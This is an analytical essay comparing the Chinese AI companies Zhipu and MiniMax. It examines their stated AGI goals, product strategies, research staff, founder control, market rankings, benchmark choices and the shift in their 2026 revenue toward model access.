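The company's price figures need checking, however. MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) says that running its M2.5 model continuously costs US$1 an hour at an output of 100 tokens per second, and that US$10,000 would keep four agents running for a year. A year has 8,760 hours, so at that rate four agents would cost about US$35,000. The US$10,000 figure would be correct if each agent cost about 29 cents an hour, perhaps at a slower speed.

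### Multimodality "instead of LLMs"?

ChinaTalk interprets the multimodal argument to mean that MiniMax believes the pursuit of higher machine intelligence "should focus on multimodality instead of LLMs". It says this belief may explain the strong growth of the company's audio and video models.

The filing does not support the words "instead of". MiniMax lists language models first when it introduces its foundation models, ahead of video and audio, and describes itself as one of the earliest companies in the world to develop them. It also calls the M series its "flagship family of large language models". This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the phrase may mean only that the M series is the most important of its language models, and MiniMax also uses "flagship" for Hailuo AI.

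MiniMax released a text model in April 2022, its first speech model in November 2023 and its first video model in August 2024, according to the list of milestones in the draft filing's chapter *History, Reorganization and Corporate Structure*. The language models M1 and M2 are also the closest to the company's stated goal, since reasoning, planning, programming and the use of other software all depend mainly on them.

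ChinaTalk is right that MiniMax wanted to look different from developers that concentrate on text. In the business chapter, the company says that prioritizing video generation sets it apart from them. But MiniMax is claiming to do more than language models, and its leaders still place it among language-model developers. When a journalist asked the founder and chief executive, Yan Junjie, in May 2026 when MiniMax might become profitable, he replied that the core issue for "the large language model sector" was how to speed up development, China Daily reported. Xue also described himself as a participant in that sector.

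Zhipu also builds models for images, video and speech, so it differs less from MiniMax than ChinaTalk suggests. The two companies differ more in how they describe the path to general intelligence and in what they were selling when they listed.

| | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of the goal | AI that matches or surpasses humans across all cognitive tasks, with consciousness as the last stage | AI that performs the full range of human intellectual tasks |
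| Route | Five stages in the development of language models | Text, video and audio models, improved while costs fall |
| Present position | Third of its five stages | No scale of its own; the industry overview puts current models at the threshold of OpenAI's third level, agents |
| Admitted uncertainty | AGI may be unattainable, and the last two stages are not guaranteed | Research in general may fail or become obsolete |
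| Product that benefits | Access to GLM models, mostly for organisations | Talkie/Xingye and Hailuo AI, mostly for individuals |

The two filings agree most on current progress. Both place it around the third of five steps and associate that step with agents. They differ more on uncertainty. Zhipu warns about AGI itself. MiniMax made a vaguer promise that needed less qualification, and its warning about research spending covers any project that might disappoint.

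### Do the definitions follow the products?

ChinaTalk applies its broader thesis, that companies describe the future of AI to suit their present products, to both prospectuses.

MiniMax's multimodal argument fits its business well. Talkie/Xingye, a companion app, and Hailuo AI, a video generator, together brought in about two-thirds of revenue in the first nine months of 2025, and both need more than text. An investor who accepts that advanced AI must see and speak has a reason to regard these products as steps towards it rather than distractions.

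MiniMax's goal is a poor fit for its best-selling product, the companion app Talkie/Xingye. Learning, reasoning and planning describe the company's agent application, which supplied only 1.4% of revenue in that period and had about 10,300 paying users, against 1.39 million for Talkie/Xingye. MiniMax leaves emotions out of its goal although it sells companions, while Zhipu, which sells mostly to companies and public bodies, includes them in its roadmap. One would expect the reverse if each company had simply derived its definition from its products.

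Zhipu had no products for its upper stages, so they are easier to explain as a justification for research spending or as something its scientists believed. Its August 2026 ladder fits ChinaTalk's thesis better, because it has no step for consciousness but has one for coding, which was by then Zhipu's main source of revenue.

Alternatively, the founders' beliefs may have come first and the products followed. Some evidence for this is in a risk factor about MiniMax's short operating history, where the company had no reason to boast. It warns that it "only commenced the development of models across multiple modalities in 2022". That was before Talkie appeared in June 2023 and before MiniMax had any revenue, so the company cannot have begun its multimodal work to defend products already on sale, though it could still have had such products in mind.

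The story of the first investors points to that possibility. Turing Post, a newsletter about AI, reports that the game studio miHoYo backed Yan because it expected future games to need the multimodal models he proposed to build. Turing Post dates the investment to 2022, while the prospectus dates miHoYo's first investment to 2021, but both dates are before Talkie. If the account is right, Yan had the technical idea early, and an investor already saw a commercial use for it in entertainment.

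Turing Post also says that from its first day MiniMax declared itself "B2C first", meaning it would put consumers ahead of businesses. But according to the company's accounts, 78% of its revenue in 2023, the first year it had any, came from businesses and developers. Talkie was on sale for only part of that year, so this doesn't disprove the declaration, but it is a reason to be cautious about a founding story told after the consumer products had succeeded.

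The World Economic Forum's undated profile *MiniMax* describes a company that combines text, voice and vision in one "universal large model engine" and wants to create intelligence together with its users. In the filing, MiniMax says that feedback from its growing number of users helps it improve its products quickly. If that feedback also improves the models, a popular app helps the company's research as well as earning income, and it makes little sense to ask which of the two the company really cared about.

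MiniMax's product changes in 2026 allow a better test. The annual report discusses the M2.5 text model and its use by agents before video and speech. Average daily token use of the M2 series was over six times as high in February 2026 as in December 2025, and use through the company's coding subscription grew more than tenfold. In July, MiniMax allocated 80% of its new capital to infrastructure and research and the other 20% to selling agent products, whereas the product share of its IPO money had also covered Talkie and Hailuo AI. The company description on its website now gives MiniMax Code and MiniMax Design as example products and does not mention the two apps that earned most of its revenue before the listing.

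MiniMax's goal hardly changed over the same months. "Artificial General Intelligence" on the website is a more familiar name for the range of tasks in the filing, and MiniMax still develops video and speech models. ChinaTalk's thesis therefore explains which parts of its work MiniMax emphasised better than it explains the goal. The goal was so broad that MiniMax could move from companions to coding agents without revising it, so its stability is little evidence of how firmly the founders believed in it.

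## Research staff, founders and working culture

Zhipu and MiniMax are both pursuing general intelligence, and most of their employees are researchers. In mid-2025 Zhipu had 657 people in research and development and 145 in sales and marketing. MiniMax had 284 researchers at the end of September 2025, or 73.8% of its staff, which implies a total of about 385. Deep News' *Another AI Unicorn Rushes for Hong Kong IPO* (2025) gives the same total and an average employee age of 29. ChinaTalk puts the average age of the research team alone at under 30.

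Zhipu's total headcount is less certain. *Knowledge Atlas Technology JSC Ltd Investor Relations*, a page on the financial data site Alpha Spread, gives 883 full-time employees but no date. If the figure is from mid-2025, it leaves a plausible 81 people for administration and everything else, and puts about 74% of staff in research.

| | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Research staff | 657 (June 2025) | 284 (September 2025) |
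| All employees | 883 (undated) | 385 (September 2025), 568 (June 2026) |
| Share in research | About 74%, if the total is from mid-2025 | 73.8% |
| Research spending per researcher, at an annual rate | About US$670,000 | About US$850,000 |

The last row shows each company's 2025 research spending per research employee. Most of that spending went on computing power rather than salaries, so even a small team can be very expensive.

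### Zhipu's academic roots

Zhipu AI lists "deep academic roots" among its strengths in the *Summary*, the opening chapter of its draft filing, and calls them the cornerstone of its technological leadership. The prospectus profiles six technical leaders and gives five of them the title "Dr". Du Zhengxiao took both his degrees in computer science at Tsinghua University, and Gu Xiaotao took his first degree there before earning a doctorate in the United States. The chief executive, Zhang Peng, worked on knowledge graphs, which are databases of facts and the relations between them, before he helped develop the GLM models.

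Zhipu's closest tie is to Tsinghua's Knowledge Engineering Group. The company says it "co-established" the group with the computer science department, although the group is older than Zhipu and Zhipu grew out of it. Zhipu also runs a foundation model laboratory with Tsinghua and Peking University, and works with several other Chinese universities.

Under the partnership contracts, Zhipu usually supplies the money, data and materials, while the university appoints a lead professor and researchers and has to meet the project's targets. Zhipu generally owns the results, and only four of its 86 registered Chinese patents had a university or research institute as co-owner. These arrangements have a lot in common with commissioned work, although Zhipu says it does not outsource any research.

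The purpose of the joint projects is also unclear. Zhipu says its own staff work on the principles of large models, training and algorithms, while the university projects mainly explore applications in particular fields. But in the same passage it describes the university projects as more fundamental and closer to basic research. Both descriptions could be true of different projects, but the passage doesn't show how much the universities contribute to the GLM models.

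The collaborations help more clearly with recruitment. Zhipu says they let it identify promising scientists early, and it takes university students as interns alongside its research staff. The interns sign confidentiality and non-compete terms, and Zhipu keeps the rights to what they develop, even after they leave. Getting to know good students before they graduate may be worth more than the patents to a company competing with much larger employers.

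Zhipu's in-house researchers concentrate on general models, which the company sells through its MaaS platform. A customer support team helps buyers adapt the models to their own work. Zhipu also expects large customers to provide industry knowledge and data on how people use its models, which it can apply to later versions. This gives researchers a reason to care about a bank's or phone maker's problems, although spending too long on one customer leaves them less time for the general model.

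### Tang Jie and X-Lab

The six profiles do not include Tang Jie, the Tsinghua professor whose slides set out Zhipu's theory of AGI. In the same section of the prospectus, Zhipu names Zhang Bo, a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, as chief scientist, a title Tang has also used. Zhang is best known for a mathematical theory of problem-solving that long predates today's language models.

Tang nevertheless appears to have great influence over the research agenda. He announced the research division X-Lab in a letter and presented the July 2026 plan for reaching AGI. An investor who relied on the six profiles to learn who directs Zhipu's research would have missed him.

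X-Lab gives some support to Zhipu's description of itself as academic, since a company interested only in its next product would have little reason to set up a separate group for ideas that might fail. Zhipu may also have wanted good news for investors and recruits on its first day of trading. The best test would be how many people and how much computing time X-Lab receives, and whether any of its ideas end up in a GLM model.

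### MiniMax's flat structure

MiniMax lists a "flat and nimble organizational structure" among its strengths. It divides its researchers into groups for text, video, audio, computing infrastructure and product development. Each project begins with a feasibility study, then the team writes a plan and colleagues review it. Researchers test the idea in small experiments, and the company commits computing power to a full training run only if these go well. The last stage is release, which follows safety and legal checks, and the company then makes changes in response to users. MiniMax reports no outside research collaboration that is important to its operations, so it lacks Zhipu's supply of professors and students.

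The best evidence of MiniMax's flat structure is its senior management, which consists entirely of the four executive directors, according to *Directors and Senior Management*, a chapter of the draft filing. Yan Junjie, 36, is chairman, chief executive and chief technology officer, and also leads the research team. Yun Yeyi, 31, is chief operating officer and is responsible for products and sales. The heads of research on MiniMax's two most important kinds of model sit on the board with them: Zhao Pengyu, 29, leads work on language models, and Zhou Yucong, 32, leads work on visual models.

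MiniMax also seems willing to promote people quickly. Zhao joined in August 2023 from Hulu's Beijing company, where he had worked on recommendation algorithms for streaming video. He was a director less than two years later. Zhao and Zhou have master's degrees, and Yan is the only one of the four with a doctorate. Academic standing is much more prominent in Zhipu's profiles.

Two of MiniMax's descriptions of its people are less exact. The company says its core research team includes experts from Microsoft, Google, Meta, Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek. None of the three core members it profiles came from those companies, though others on the team may well have. Yan and Zhou had worked at SenseTime, a Chinese company known for image recognition, and Zhou had then moved to Huawei. MiniMax also says "a group of engineers" founded it, and names Yan and Yun as its founders. Yun has an engineering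 degree, but at SenseTime she worked in fundraising, strategy and new business.

A flat structure can speed up decisions because researchers have fewer managers to persuade, but it also leaves fewer people who can stop a bad idea that comes from the top. That risk is greater than usual at MiniMax, because the chief executive is also the chief technology officer and can settle both technical and commercial disputes himself.

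### Is MiniMax more efficient?

MiniMax counts organisational efficiency among the foundations of its business. Its staff numbers seem to support this, since it built competitive text, video and speech models with fewer than half as many researchers as Zhipu. But staff are only part of the cost. MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* puts total employee pay at US$68.9 million and research spending at US$296.9 million. Even if every employee had been a researcher, pay would have made up less than a quarter of research spending. If MiniMax uses computing power efficiently, that matters more to its costs than having few managers.

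MiniMax is also outgrowing the size at which a flat structure is easy to maintain. It had 568 employees at the end of June 2026, nearly 50% more than nine months earlier. Administrative costs doubled compared with the first half of 2025, which MiniMax attributes partly to share awards, outside advisers and more staff in management departments. Revenue grew faster, so administration fell from 49% of revenue to 26%. The lower share suggests financial efficiency, but it does not show whether a researcher hired in 2026 can reach Yan as easily as one hired in 2023.

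A talk on "AI-native" organisations gives limited evidence of how MiniMax expects people to use AI in their own work. The speaker, Hu, who also presented MiniMax's product history, advised companies to begin with the tasks employees most dislike. She recommended giving staff an allowance of tokens to build agents that automate their work, and treating token use as a measure of efficiency. However, someone can use a great many tokens and produce nothing useful. She also said AI lets product managers build working demonstrations without waiting for engineers, which helps keep a company flat. Her advice does not establish how MiniMax's employees actually work.

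Yan has favoured research when describing how it relates to products. "We're not optimizing for MAUs" (monthly active users), he said in remarks that Turing Post quotes, adding that the aim was better models. The executive directors' roles partly fit this account, since two of the four run model research and only Yun is mainly responsible for products. MiniMax still gave investors several tables of user numbers, as consumer app companies usually do.

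### Who can set the research agenda

Shareholders elect the directors, who choose the managers, but they do not vote on research projects. Their voting power therefore matters mainly because it determines who could replace the person setting the research agenda.

At MiniMax, nobody could replace Yan without his consent. He and Yun hold Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, while everyone else has Class A shares with one vote. MiniMax redacted the resulting percentages from its draft summary but left in the numbers of shares. Those numbers, the totals in *Share Capital* and the 25.4 million shares in the basic offering imply that Yan would control about 72% of the votes with about 25% of the shares. Yun would have about 7% of the votes with less than 3% of the shares. MiniMax would have to issue more than 450 million further Class A shares, more than all the shares it had at listing,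 before Yan lost his majority.

Yan's extra votes do not count on a few questions, such as changing the company's constitution or appointing independent directors, where every share has one vote. Under Hong Kong's rules, a founder's extra votes also end if he dies or leaves the board. If Yan left, MiniMax would therefore lose its chief technologist and its controlling shareholder at the same time.

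The company argues that unequal voting rights let it benefit from its founders' "continuing vision and leadership". The argument has some merit, because general intelligence is a distant goal and shareholders who wanted quick profits might cut the research first. But the same voting rights would protect Yan if he chose the wrong technical route. He could move most of the computing power from video to coding agents, or back, and the other shareholders could object but not remove him.

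The board provides only a modest check. At listing, its five non-executive members were an Alibaba investment manager, the president of the game studio miHoYo, an investment banker, an accounting professor and a theoretical physicist. They could question spending and conflicts of interest, but for technical judgments they would depend heavily on Yan and his two research leaders. Hong Kong's governance code recommends that different people serve as chairman and chief executive, but MiniMax still combined the posts in mid-2026, saying this gives it consistent leadership and faster decisions. In August, MiniMax appointed a new director, Dr Li, to chair the committee that monitors the unequal voting rights.

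Zhipu's founders have less power. They and the companies through which they hold shares act together, and had about 33% of the shares before the offering and roughly 30% after it, with one vote per share. Chinese company law requires two-thirds of the votes cast for major changes such as amending the articles of association, so the group can block these changes if holders of more than about a tenth of the shares don't vote. If every shareholder voted, the founders would need support from some of the others, who include state investors, to win an ordinary vote.

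In principle, this makes Zhipu's research agenda more open to challenge. Tang can announce a laboratory, but the founders don't have enough votes to guarantee that the board will keep funding it. In practice, investors who bought shares in a company founded to pursue AGI may be slow to overrule its scientists, especially while revenue is growing.

### The struggle to keep researchers

In its risk factors, MiniMax warns that it may fail to hire or keep enough qualified researchers, and that many competitors have more money to spend on hiring. Almost any technology company could write the same, but MiniMax's pay figures are better evidence that the problem is real. In the first nine months of 2025, the non-directors among its five highest-paid people earned a total of US$4.70 million. That was nearly four times the figure for the whole of 2024, and more than twice what all the directors together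 received. MiniMax does not say what these people did, but the sums suggest that it had to pay some employees far more than its directors.

Shares have become a larger part of pay since the listing. The cost of share awards rose from US$6.6 million in the first half of 2025 to US$28.2 million in the first half of 2026, which accounted for about two-thirds of the total increase in staff pay. Before the offering, an employee platform called MiniMax Gene held about 7.5% of the company. Its shares carry one vote each, so employees can profit from MiniMax's success without having much say in how it is run. According to the prospectus, Zhao and Zhou held no shares, although they led two of the main research groups. They may have had other awards, but neither had a stake close to the founders'.

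MiniMax also recruits beyond computer science. Yicai's *Chinese AI Startup MiniMax Launches New Cross-Sector Recruitment Program for Top Experts* describes a scheme called "10x Team" for specialists in fields such as economics, life sciences and materials chemistry, with pay of at least RMB100,000 a month. MiniMax wants them to use their expertise to give its models new abilities. The scheme supports the view that MiniMax cares more about ability than about a conventional AI career. It also suggests that young programmers cannot supply all the knowledge a general model needs.

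Both companies use contracts as well as money to retain staff. MiniMax can bar employees from joining listed competitors or starting a rival business for up to 24 months after they leave. Zhipu can, at its sole discretion, do the same to certain staff for up to two years. Chinese labour law limits such bans to two years and requires an employer that enforces one to compensate the former employee. Zhipu also claims the rights to inventions its employees make while employed there, as far as the law permits.

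MiniMax's leaders might never have joined under similar restrictions. Yun left SenseTime in January 2022 and joined MiniMax that March. Zhou left Huawei and joined in the same month. A two-year ban that covered MiniMax would have kept both from starting until 2024. MiniMax states that, to the best of its knowledge, none of its executive directors or key researchers has broken a non-compete agreement with a previous employer. This offers some reassurance, but a new employer does not always know what its recruits signed.

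Zhipu and MiniMax both prepare for departures. Zhipu asks key employees why they are leaving and trains others to limit the damage. MiniMax says it keeps capable successors ready and requires a thorough handover. These measures could work for a research group leader, but they are less convincing for Yan, because a trained deputy could not simply inherit Yan's four jobs and majority of votes. MiniMax had not needed to replace Yan by 21 August 2026, when all four executive directors were still in place.

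### Working life below the top

A prospectus counts employees on particular dates, so it can hide high turnover. MiniMax's growth from 385 to 568 employees could mean that it hired 183 people and lost nobody, or that it hired 300 and lost 117. Losing that many would be a serious problem for a company that depends on its researchers' experience. The stability of four directors doesn't show how many employees left, because directors have much more reason to stay than a 26-year-old engineer with offers from larger companies.

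An organisation chart also can't show whether that engineer feels free to tell Yan or Tang that an experiment is a mistake. Average age doesn't show this either, because young teams can be deferential and professors can enjoy an argument. Working hours are another gap. Some Chinese technology companies became notorious for "996", a schedule from nine in the morning to nine at night, six days a week. The accounts can't show whether high output per employee comes from good organisation or very long days.

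Interviews with chief executives do little to fill these gaps, since chief executives describe the company they want recruits and investors to see. Former employees would be better sources, particularly on how leaders divide computing time between teams. That division matters because a researcher at either company with an excellent idea and a supportive manager still needs chips to test it.

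## How each company places itself among its competitors

The large technology companies that can outbid Zhipu and MiniMax for researchers also compete with them for customers. Each start-up found a market in which it ranked well, though neither was close to being the largest AI developer when it listed. Zhipu compared itself with other companies that sell language models in China, while MiniMax compared itself with developers worldwide. MiniMax's revenue measure excluded on-premise work, from which Zhipu earned most of its money.

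### Independent developers and technology giants

Zhipu divides China's suppliers of language models into "independent" and "non-independent" providers, based on their history rather than their ownership. Independent providers have built their technology, products and business around language models from their early days. Non-independent providers, which Zhipu says are typically technology giants, added language models to an existing business.

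Zhipu admits that the giants have a large advantage, because they can promote new AI products to the huge number of people who already use their other services. But it argues that some customers would rather not buy from them. A business may hesitate to rely on a supplier that competes with it elsewhere, and in some industries customers worry about falling into a giant's sphere of influence, or appearing to. Zhipu expects such customers to prefer a "pure-play" provider, one that sells only AI.

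This is plausible for some of Zhipu's customers. ChinaTalk lists five private-sector clients that Zhipu names in its prospectus, including Kingsoft Office, whose word processor and spreadsheets compete with online office tools from Alibaba and Tencent. The dairy company Mengniu, which used Zhipu's model for a nutrition adviser, has less obvious reason to fear a technology giant. A third, the academic database AMiner, was more closely connected to Zhipu than most customers because Tang Jie created it at Tsinghua.

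Open models weaken the argument. A retailer that distrusts Alibaba can download an open Qwen model and run it on its own machines, without sending Alibaba any data. It would still depend on Alibaba for the next version, but it could switch to another developer's model if Alibaba stopped releasing open ones. Businesses can also use several suppliers. According to MiniMax's consultant, CIC, they often use three or more models and send each task to the one that suits it best.

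The giants also own stakes in both start-ups. ChinaTalk names Meituan and Tencent as investors in Zhipu, and subsidiaries of Tencent and Alibaba as major early investors in MiniMax. Meituan, best known for food delivery, held about 4.3% of Zhipu before the offering. A stake of that size doesn't give Meituan control of Zhipu or access to what Zhipu's customers do with its models, but it does rule Zhipu out for a rival delivery company that wants an AI supplier with no ties to Meituan.

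Alibaba develops models that compete with MiniMax's, but it also owns shares in the company, has an investment manager on its board and pays to use its models. At the time of the listing, MiniMax capped Alibaba's purchases at about US$0.65 million for 2026, rising to US$1.5 million in 2028, and it later revised the caps. MiniMax told investors that doing business with Alibaba would introduce it to more customers and industries. Zhipu, by contrast, presents its distance from the technology giants as a reason to buy from it.

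### Zhipu's second place

Zhipu says it was China's largest independent developer of general-purpose language models in 2024 and the second-largest overall. The ranking comes from Frost & Sullivan, which received RMB600,000 for its industry report, a fee that did not depend on whether the listing succeeded.

| Rank | Company | Revenue (RMB billion) | Share given by Zhipu | Share of the whole market |
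|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Company A (probably iFlytek) | 0.44 | 9.4% | 8.3% |
| 2 | Zhipu | 0.31 | 6.6% | 5.9% |
| 3 | Company B (probably Alibaba) | 0.30 | 6.4% | 5.7% |
| 4 | Company C (probably SenseTime) | 0.29 | 6.1% | 5.4% |
| 5 | Company D (probably Baidu) | 0.22 | 4.7% | 4.2% |

Zhipu's prospectus describes four rivals without naming them. ChinaTalk writes as though the prospectus gave their names, but the names are inferences from the short descriptions of each company. The inferences seem safe. Company B, for instance, was founded in 1999, has its headquarters in Hangzhou, runs online shops and cloud services, and is listed in both Hong Kong and New York, which fits Alibaba and hardly any other company.

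The word "independent" excludes even Company C (SenseTime), an AI company founded in 2014 that has fewer than 5,000 employees and mainly sells image recognition. SenseTime counts as non-independent only because it sold a different kind of AI first. It is much smaller than Alibaba, and Zhipu's customers would have little reason to fear its other businesses.

The last two columns differ because they use different totals. Frost & Sullivan estimates that organisations in China spent RMB4.7 billion on language models in 2024 and individuals another RMB0.6 billion. Zhipu's revenue of RMB312.4 million is 6.6% of the organisations' spending but 5.9% of the combined RMB5.3 billion. The industry chapter describes the ranking as one of "top LLM providers in China", with no note that it covers only part of the market. But all five companies' shares match the smaller total, so Frost & Sullivan must have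 used spending by organisations as the base.

A different market total would not change the companies' order, but losing one contract could have. Zhipu was ahead of Company B by about 0.2 percentage points of market share, or roughly RMB10 million. Zhipu's largest customer supplied 19% of its 2024 revenue, or about RMB59 million. Without that customer, Zhipu would have had about 5.4% of the market and ranked fourth.

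The research firm IDC's ranking is quite different. In *Baidu, SenseTime lead China’s market for business-focused large language models, says IDC*, Shen reports its figures for 2023, which put Baidu first with revenue of RMB350 million and Zhipu among the leaders. If Company D is Baidu, Frost & Sullivan credits it with only RMB220 million for 2024. Baidu's sales are unlikely to have fallen by more than a third in a year when, by Frost & Sullivan's count, the market more than doubled. More likely, the two firms counted different products as language-model services. Zhipu ranks near the top in both rankings, which is better evidence that it is a leading supplier than its exact position is.

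The ranking was also out of date by the time investors read it. A reader commenting on ChinaTalk's article pointed out that the figures were from 2024 and that the market had almost certainly shifted a great deal since. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer outside the top five, became famous in January 2025 with a reasoning model that anyone could download. Even an up-to-date ranking by revenue would understate DeepSeek's importance, because a bank that installs DeepSeek's free model may be a customer Zhipu has lost but adds nothing to the developer's sales.

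### MiniMax's world market

MiniMax calls itself a "global AI foundation model company". CIC divides the industry into companies that develop their own foundation models and companies that build applications on others' models. This division puts MiniMax in the same group as Google and Alibaba, whereas Zhipu's definition would separate them.

In this group, MiniMax ranked tenth in the world in 2024, with 0.3% of revenue. The leader, evidently OpenAI, had 30.1%. The companies ranked ninth to thirteenth all had a rounded share of 0.3%, so MiniMax was barely ahead of the three below it. The industry chapter nevertheless calls its position "a remarkable achievement for a startup with relatively limited resources", which is an odd phrase for a section meant to provide independent market data.

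MiniMax also claims to be the world's fourth-largest "pureplay" foundation model company. CIC's descriptions of the nine companies ahead of it seem to support this. Six have other large businesses, such as search, shopping or social media, and the remaining three appear to be OpenAI, Anthropic and the image generator Midjourney.

Zhipu is not among the fifteen companies in CIC's ranking, although it earned more than MiniMax in 2024, about US$43 million against US$30.5 million. CIC ranked companies by "model-based" revenue, which includes subscriptions to applications, online access to models and licences, but not customised systems that a developer installs on a customer's premises. Only about US$7 million of Zhipu's revenue came from the cloud, too little for a place on the list. Frost & Sullivan's measure would have disadvantaged MiniMax just as much, because MiniMax earned most of its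 money from consumers.

The two filings define "model-as-a-service" (MaaS) differently. Zhipu uses the term for everything it sells, including on-premise installation, and ChinaTalk counts 96 appearances of the acronym in its prospectus. CIC reserves it for online access and licensing. ChinaTalk describes Zhipu's strategy as software subscription centred on API calls, which are requests that a customer's software sends to a model. That describes the business Zhipu wanted better than the one it had, since about 85% of its revenue in the first half of 2025 fell outside model-as-a-service by CIC's definition.

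Each consultant also forecast that its client's main line of business would remain the larger one. Frost & Sullivan expected on-premise work to make up about three-quarters of what Chinese organisations spend on language models in 2030, and described consumers as reluctant to pay. CIC expected applications to bring in US$151.5 billion worldwide in 2029, against US$55 billion for model-as-a-service. Both forecasts could be right, since one covers China and the other the world, but each gave investors a reason to see the client's existing business as the natural choice.

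### Users, payments and low prices

MiniMax's best-known evidence that it is a global company is its total of more than 200 million users in over 200 countries and regions, though that figure counts accounts and devices over several years. Its sales are better evidence. Reuters reported in March 2026 that MiniMax's revenue rose 159% in 2025 to US$79 million, and that more than 70% of it came from outside China.

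Talkie/Xingye has a large audience, but its paying users spend little. In the first nine months of 2025, they spent an average of US$5 each, compared with US$56 for Hailuo AI and more than US$6,000 for each paying customer of the Open Platform.

The US$5 figure does not establish ChinaTalk's conclusion that AI companions have "razor-thin margins", because it measures user spending and margins also depend on costs. It also excludes advertising, which brought in US$11.2 million of Talkie/Xingye's US$18.8 million in revenue. This reliance on advertising makes the app more like a free social network, which needs a large audience more than subscribers who spend a lot, and gives MiniMax a practical reason to talk about its user numbers.

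MiniMax also competes on price, in keeping with its slogan, "Intelligence with Everyone". Its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* reports a gross profit of US$20.8 million on revenue of US$116.6 million. MiniMax therefore kept about 18 cents of each dollar after the direct costs of providing its services, up from 12 cents a year earlier. Zhipu kept about 50 cents in the first half of 2025, when it mostly installed models for organisations. MiniMax's costs are falling relative to its prices, but a business that keeps so little of each dollar needs very high sales to pay for research.

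### Which benchmarks each company chose

Both companies cite benchmarks, standard tests for comparing models, to support their positions. Zhipu says GLM-4.5 ranked third in the world across twelve benchmarks in July 2025, and first among Chinese and open-source models. It attributes the result to Frost & Sullivan, but a footnote refers to the tests "we used to evaluate GLM-4.5", which suggests that Zhipu chose them.

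The choice of tests affects the result. Seven of the twelve tests measure reasoning, three measure an agent's ability to use tools or search the web, and two measure coding. GLM-4.5's overall score of 63.2 is close to the plain average of all twelve, so reasoning counts for more than half of the score and coding for a sixth.

| Group of tests | Number of tests | GLM-4.5 | Highest score by a rival |
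|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 7 | 68.8 | 74.2 |
| Agents | 3 | 58.1 | 61.1 |
| Coding | 2 | 50.9 | 55.5 |

If the three groups had counted equally, GLM-4.5 would have scored about 59. Its rivals' scores would have changed too, so its rank might have stayed the same. A company buying a model to write software would care more about the coding score than the average. GLM-4.5 was not the best model in any of the groups.

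Zhipu also cites rankings that other organisations run. GLM-4.5 came fifth in September 2025 on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers from unnamed models. Its successor, GLM-4.6, came first that November on CodeArena, a coding leaderboard. These rankings are harder for a developer to influence than tests it has assembled itself, but there are dozens of leaderboards, they change every few weeks, and Zhipu could choose which leaderboard and month to cite. For its agent AutoGLM, Zhipu cites a leading result on AgentBench and mentions that Stanford University's AI Index recognises the test. Tang Jie and colleagues at Tsinghua helped create AgentBench, so it is less independent of Zhipu than the reference to Stanford suggests, though that doesn't make it a bad test.

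MiniMax relied more on outside rankings, often from the weeks around a model's release. Its industry chapter reports that MiniMax-M2 was among the world's three most-used models on OpenRouter within a week of its launch, and was the first Chinese model to process more than 50 billion tokens a day there. OpenRouter is an online marketplace where developers can buy access to many companies' models. Zhipu also cites it, saying that GLM-4.5 ranked among the top ten models. Usage figures show which models developers chose, which test scores cannot. But developers choose partly on price, so the measure favours a low-cost supplier like MiniMax. It also misses customers who buy directly from the company that made the model or run it on their own machines.

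### Giving models away

Zhipu lists its open-source strategy as a strength and reports more than 45 million downloads of its models. Its industry overview forecasts that open models will be important for innovation and collaboration, while closed models, which only their developers can run, will "take the lead in commercial applications and enterprise services". It attributes this lead to the professional teams that maintain closed models and provide more stable performance and better support.

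Taken literally, this forecast puts Zhipu's flagship model, GLM-4.5, in the less profitable half of the market, because Zhipu released it openly on the day it launched. But Zhipu could still make money by installing the model, adapting it to a customer's data and fixing problems. According to the forecast, these are the services businesses want, and a developer can sell them for an open model too. The forecast therefore exaggerates the difference between open and closed models, since a bank may care more about support than about whether outsiders can download the model.

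MiniMax is more explicit about the disadvantages, warning that competitors may use the models it releases. Liao reports in *Inside MiniMax's Global AI Platform Experiment* that the American hosting companies Together AI and Fireworks had MiniMax's M2.7 model running on the day of its open release, 12 April 2026, as did Nvidia, Huawei's chip business and several other Chinese chip makers. A customer who wants M2.7 can therefore pay a hosting company instead of MiniMax.

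Liao sees the release as a way to build a platform. If a model runs on many kinds of chip and through many services, more developers will design their software around it, and some may later pay MiniMax for newer models or direct access. MiniMax also gave itself a head start. CnTechPost's *Chinese AI startup MiniMax open-sources self-evolving M2.7 model* (2026) reports that M2.7 first became available in mid-March, about four weeks before the open release, and attracted so much traffic that MiniMax had to limit use at peak hours. Because MiniMax could not meet all of this demand itself, it lost less by letting others serve some of these users than it would have with enough capacity.

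Competition makes it harder for either company to stop releasing its best models openly. Zhipu released its flagship, GLM-5.1, a week before MiniMax released M2.7. If just one company had kept its best model closed, developers who wanted to run a model themselves could have used the other's.

MiniMax's second warning is about the open-source software it builds its products on. Courts have not yet interpreted many of the licences, and MiniMax says a court could read them in a way that restricts what it can sell. ChinaTalk asks whether companies will start using vague licences against competitors. The same uncertainty could hurt MiniMax when it publishes its own models, because it cannot be sure that a court in another country will enforce any conditions it sets on their use.

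### What they sold in 2026

Zhipu's open platform and API business rose from 15.2% of revenue in the first half of 2025 to 86.5% in the first half of 2026. The earlier figure is the share the prospectus gave for cloud services. Zhipu thus became a model-as-a-service company in the narrower sense that MiniMax's consultant used.

MiniMax moved in the same direction. TechNode (2026) reports that MiniMax's revenue from its open platform and enterprise services grew about eightfold to US$73.9 million, rising from 30.3% to 63.4% of total revenue. Revenue from consumer products also doubled, to US$42.6 million, but about three-quarters of the company's revenue growth came from businesses and developers.

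| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu: open platform and API | 15.2% | 86.5% |
| Zhipu: everything else | 84.8% | 13.5% |
| MiniMax: open platform and enterprise services | 30.3% | 63.4% |
| MiniMax: consumer products | 69.7% | 36.6% |

The categories don't match exactly, because MiniMax's includes custom arrangements for large customers and licences to run its models on their own systems, some of which Zhipu might have counted as on-premise work. Even so, what ChinaTalk considered the sharpest contrast between the two companies, selling model access versus consumer products, had mostly disappeared within eight months of the listings. Each company had moved away from the kind of sale that its consultant expected to remain the larger. The consultants, Frost & Sullivan and CIC, were forecasting whole markets over several years, so two companies' results don't refute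 their forecasts.

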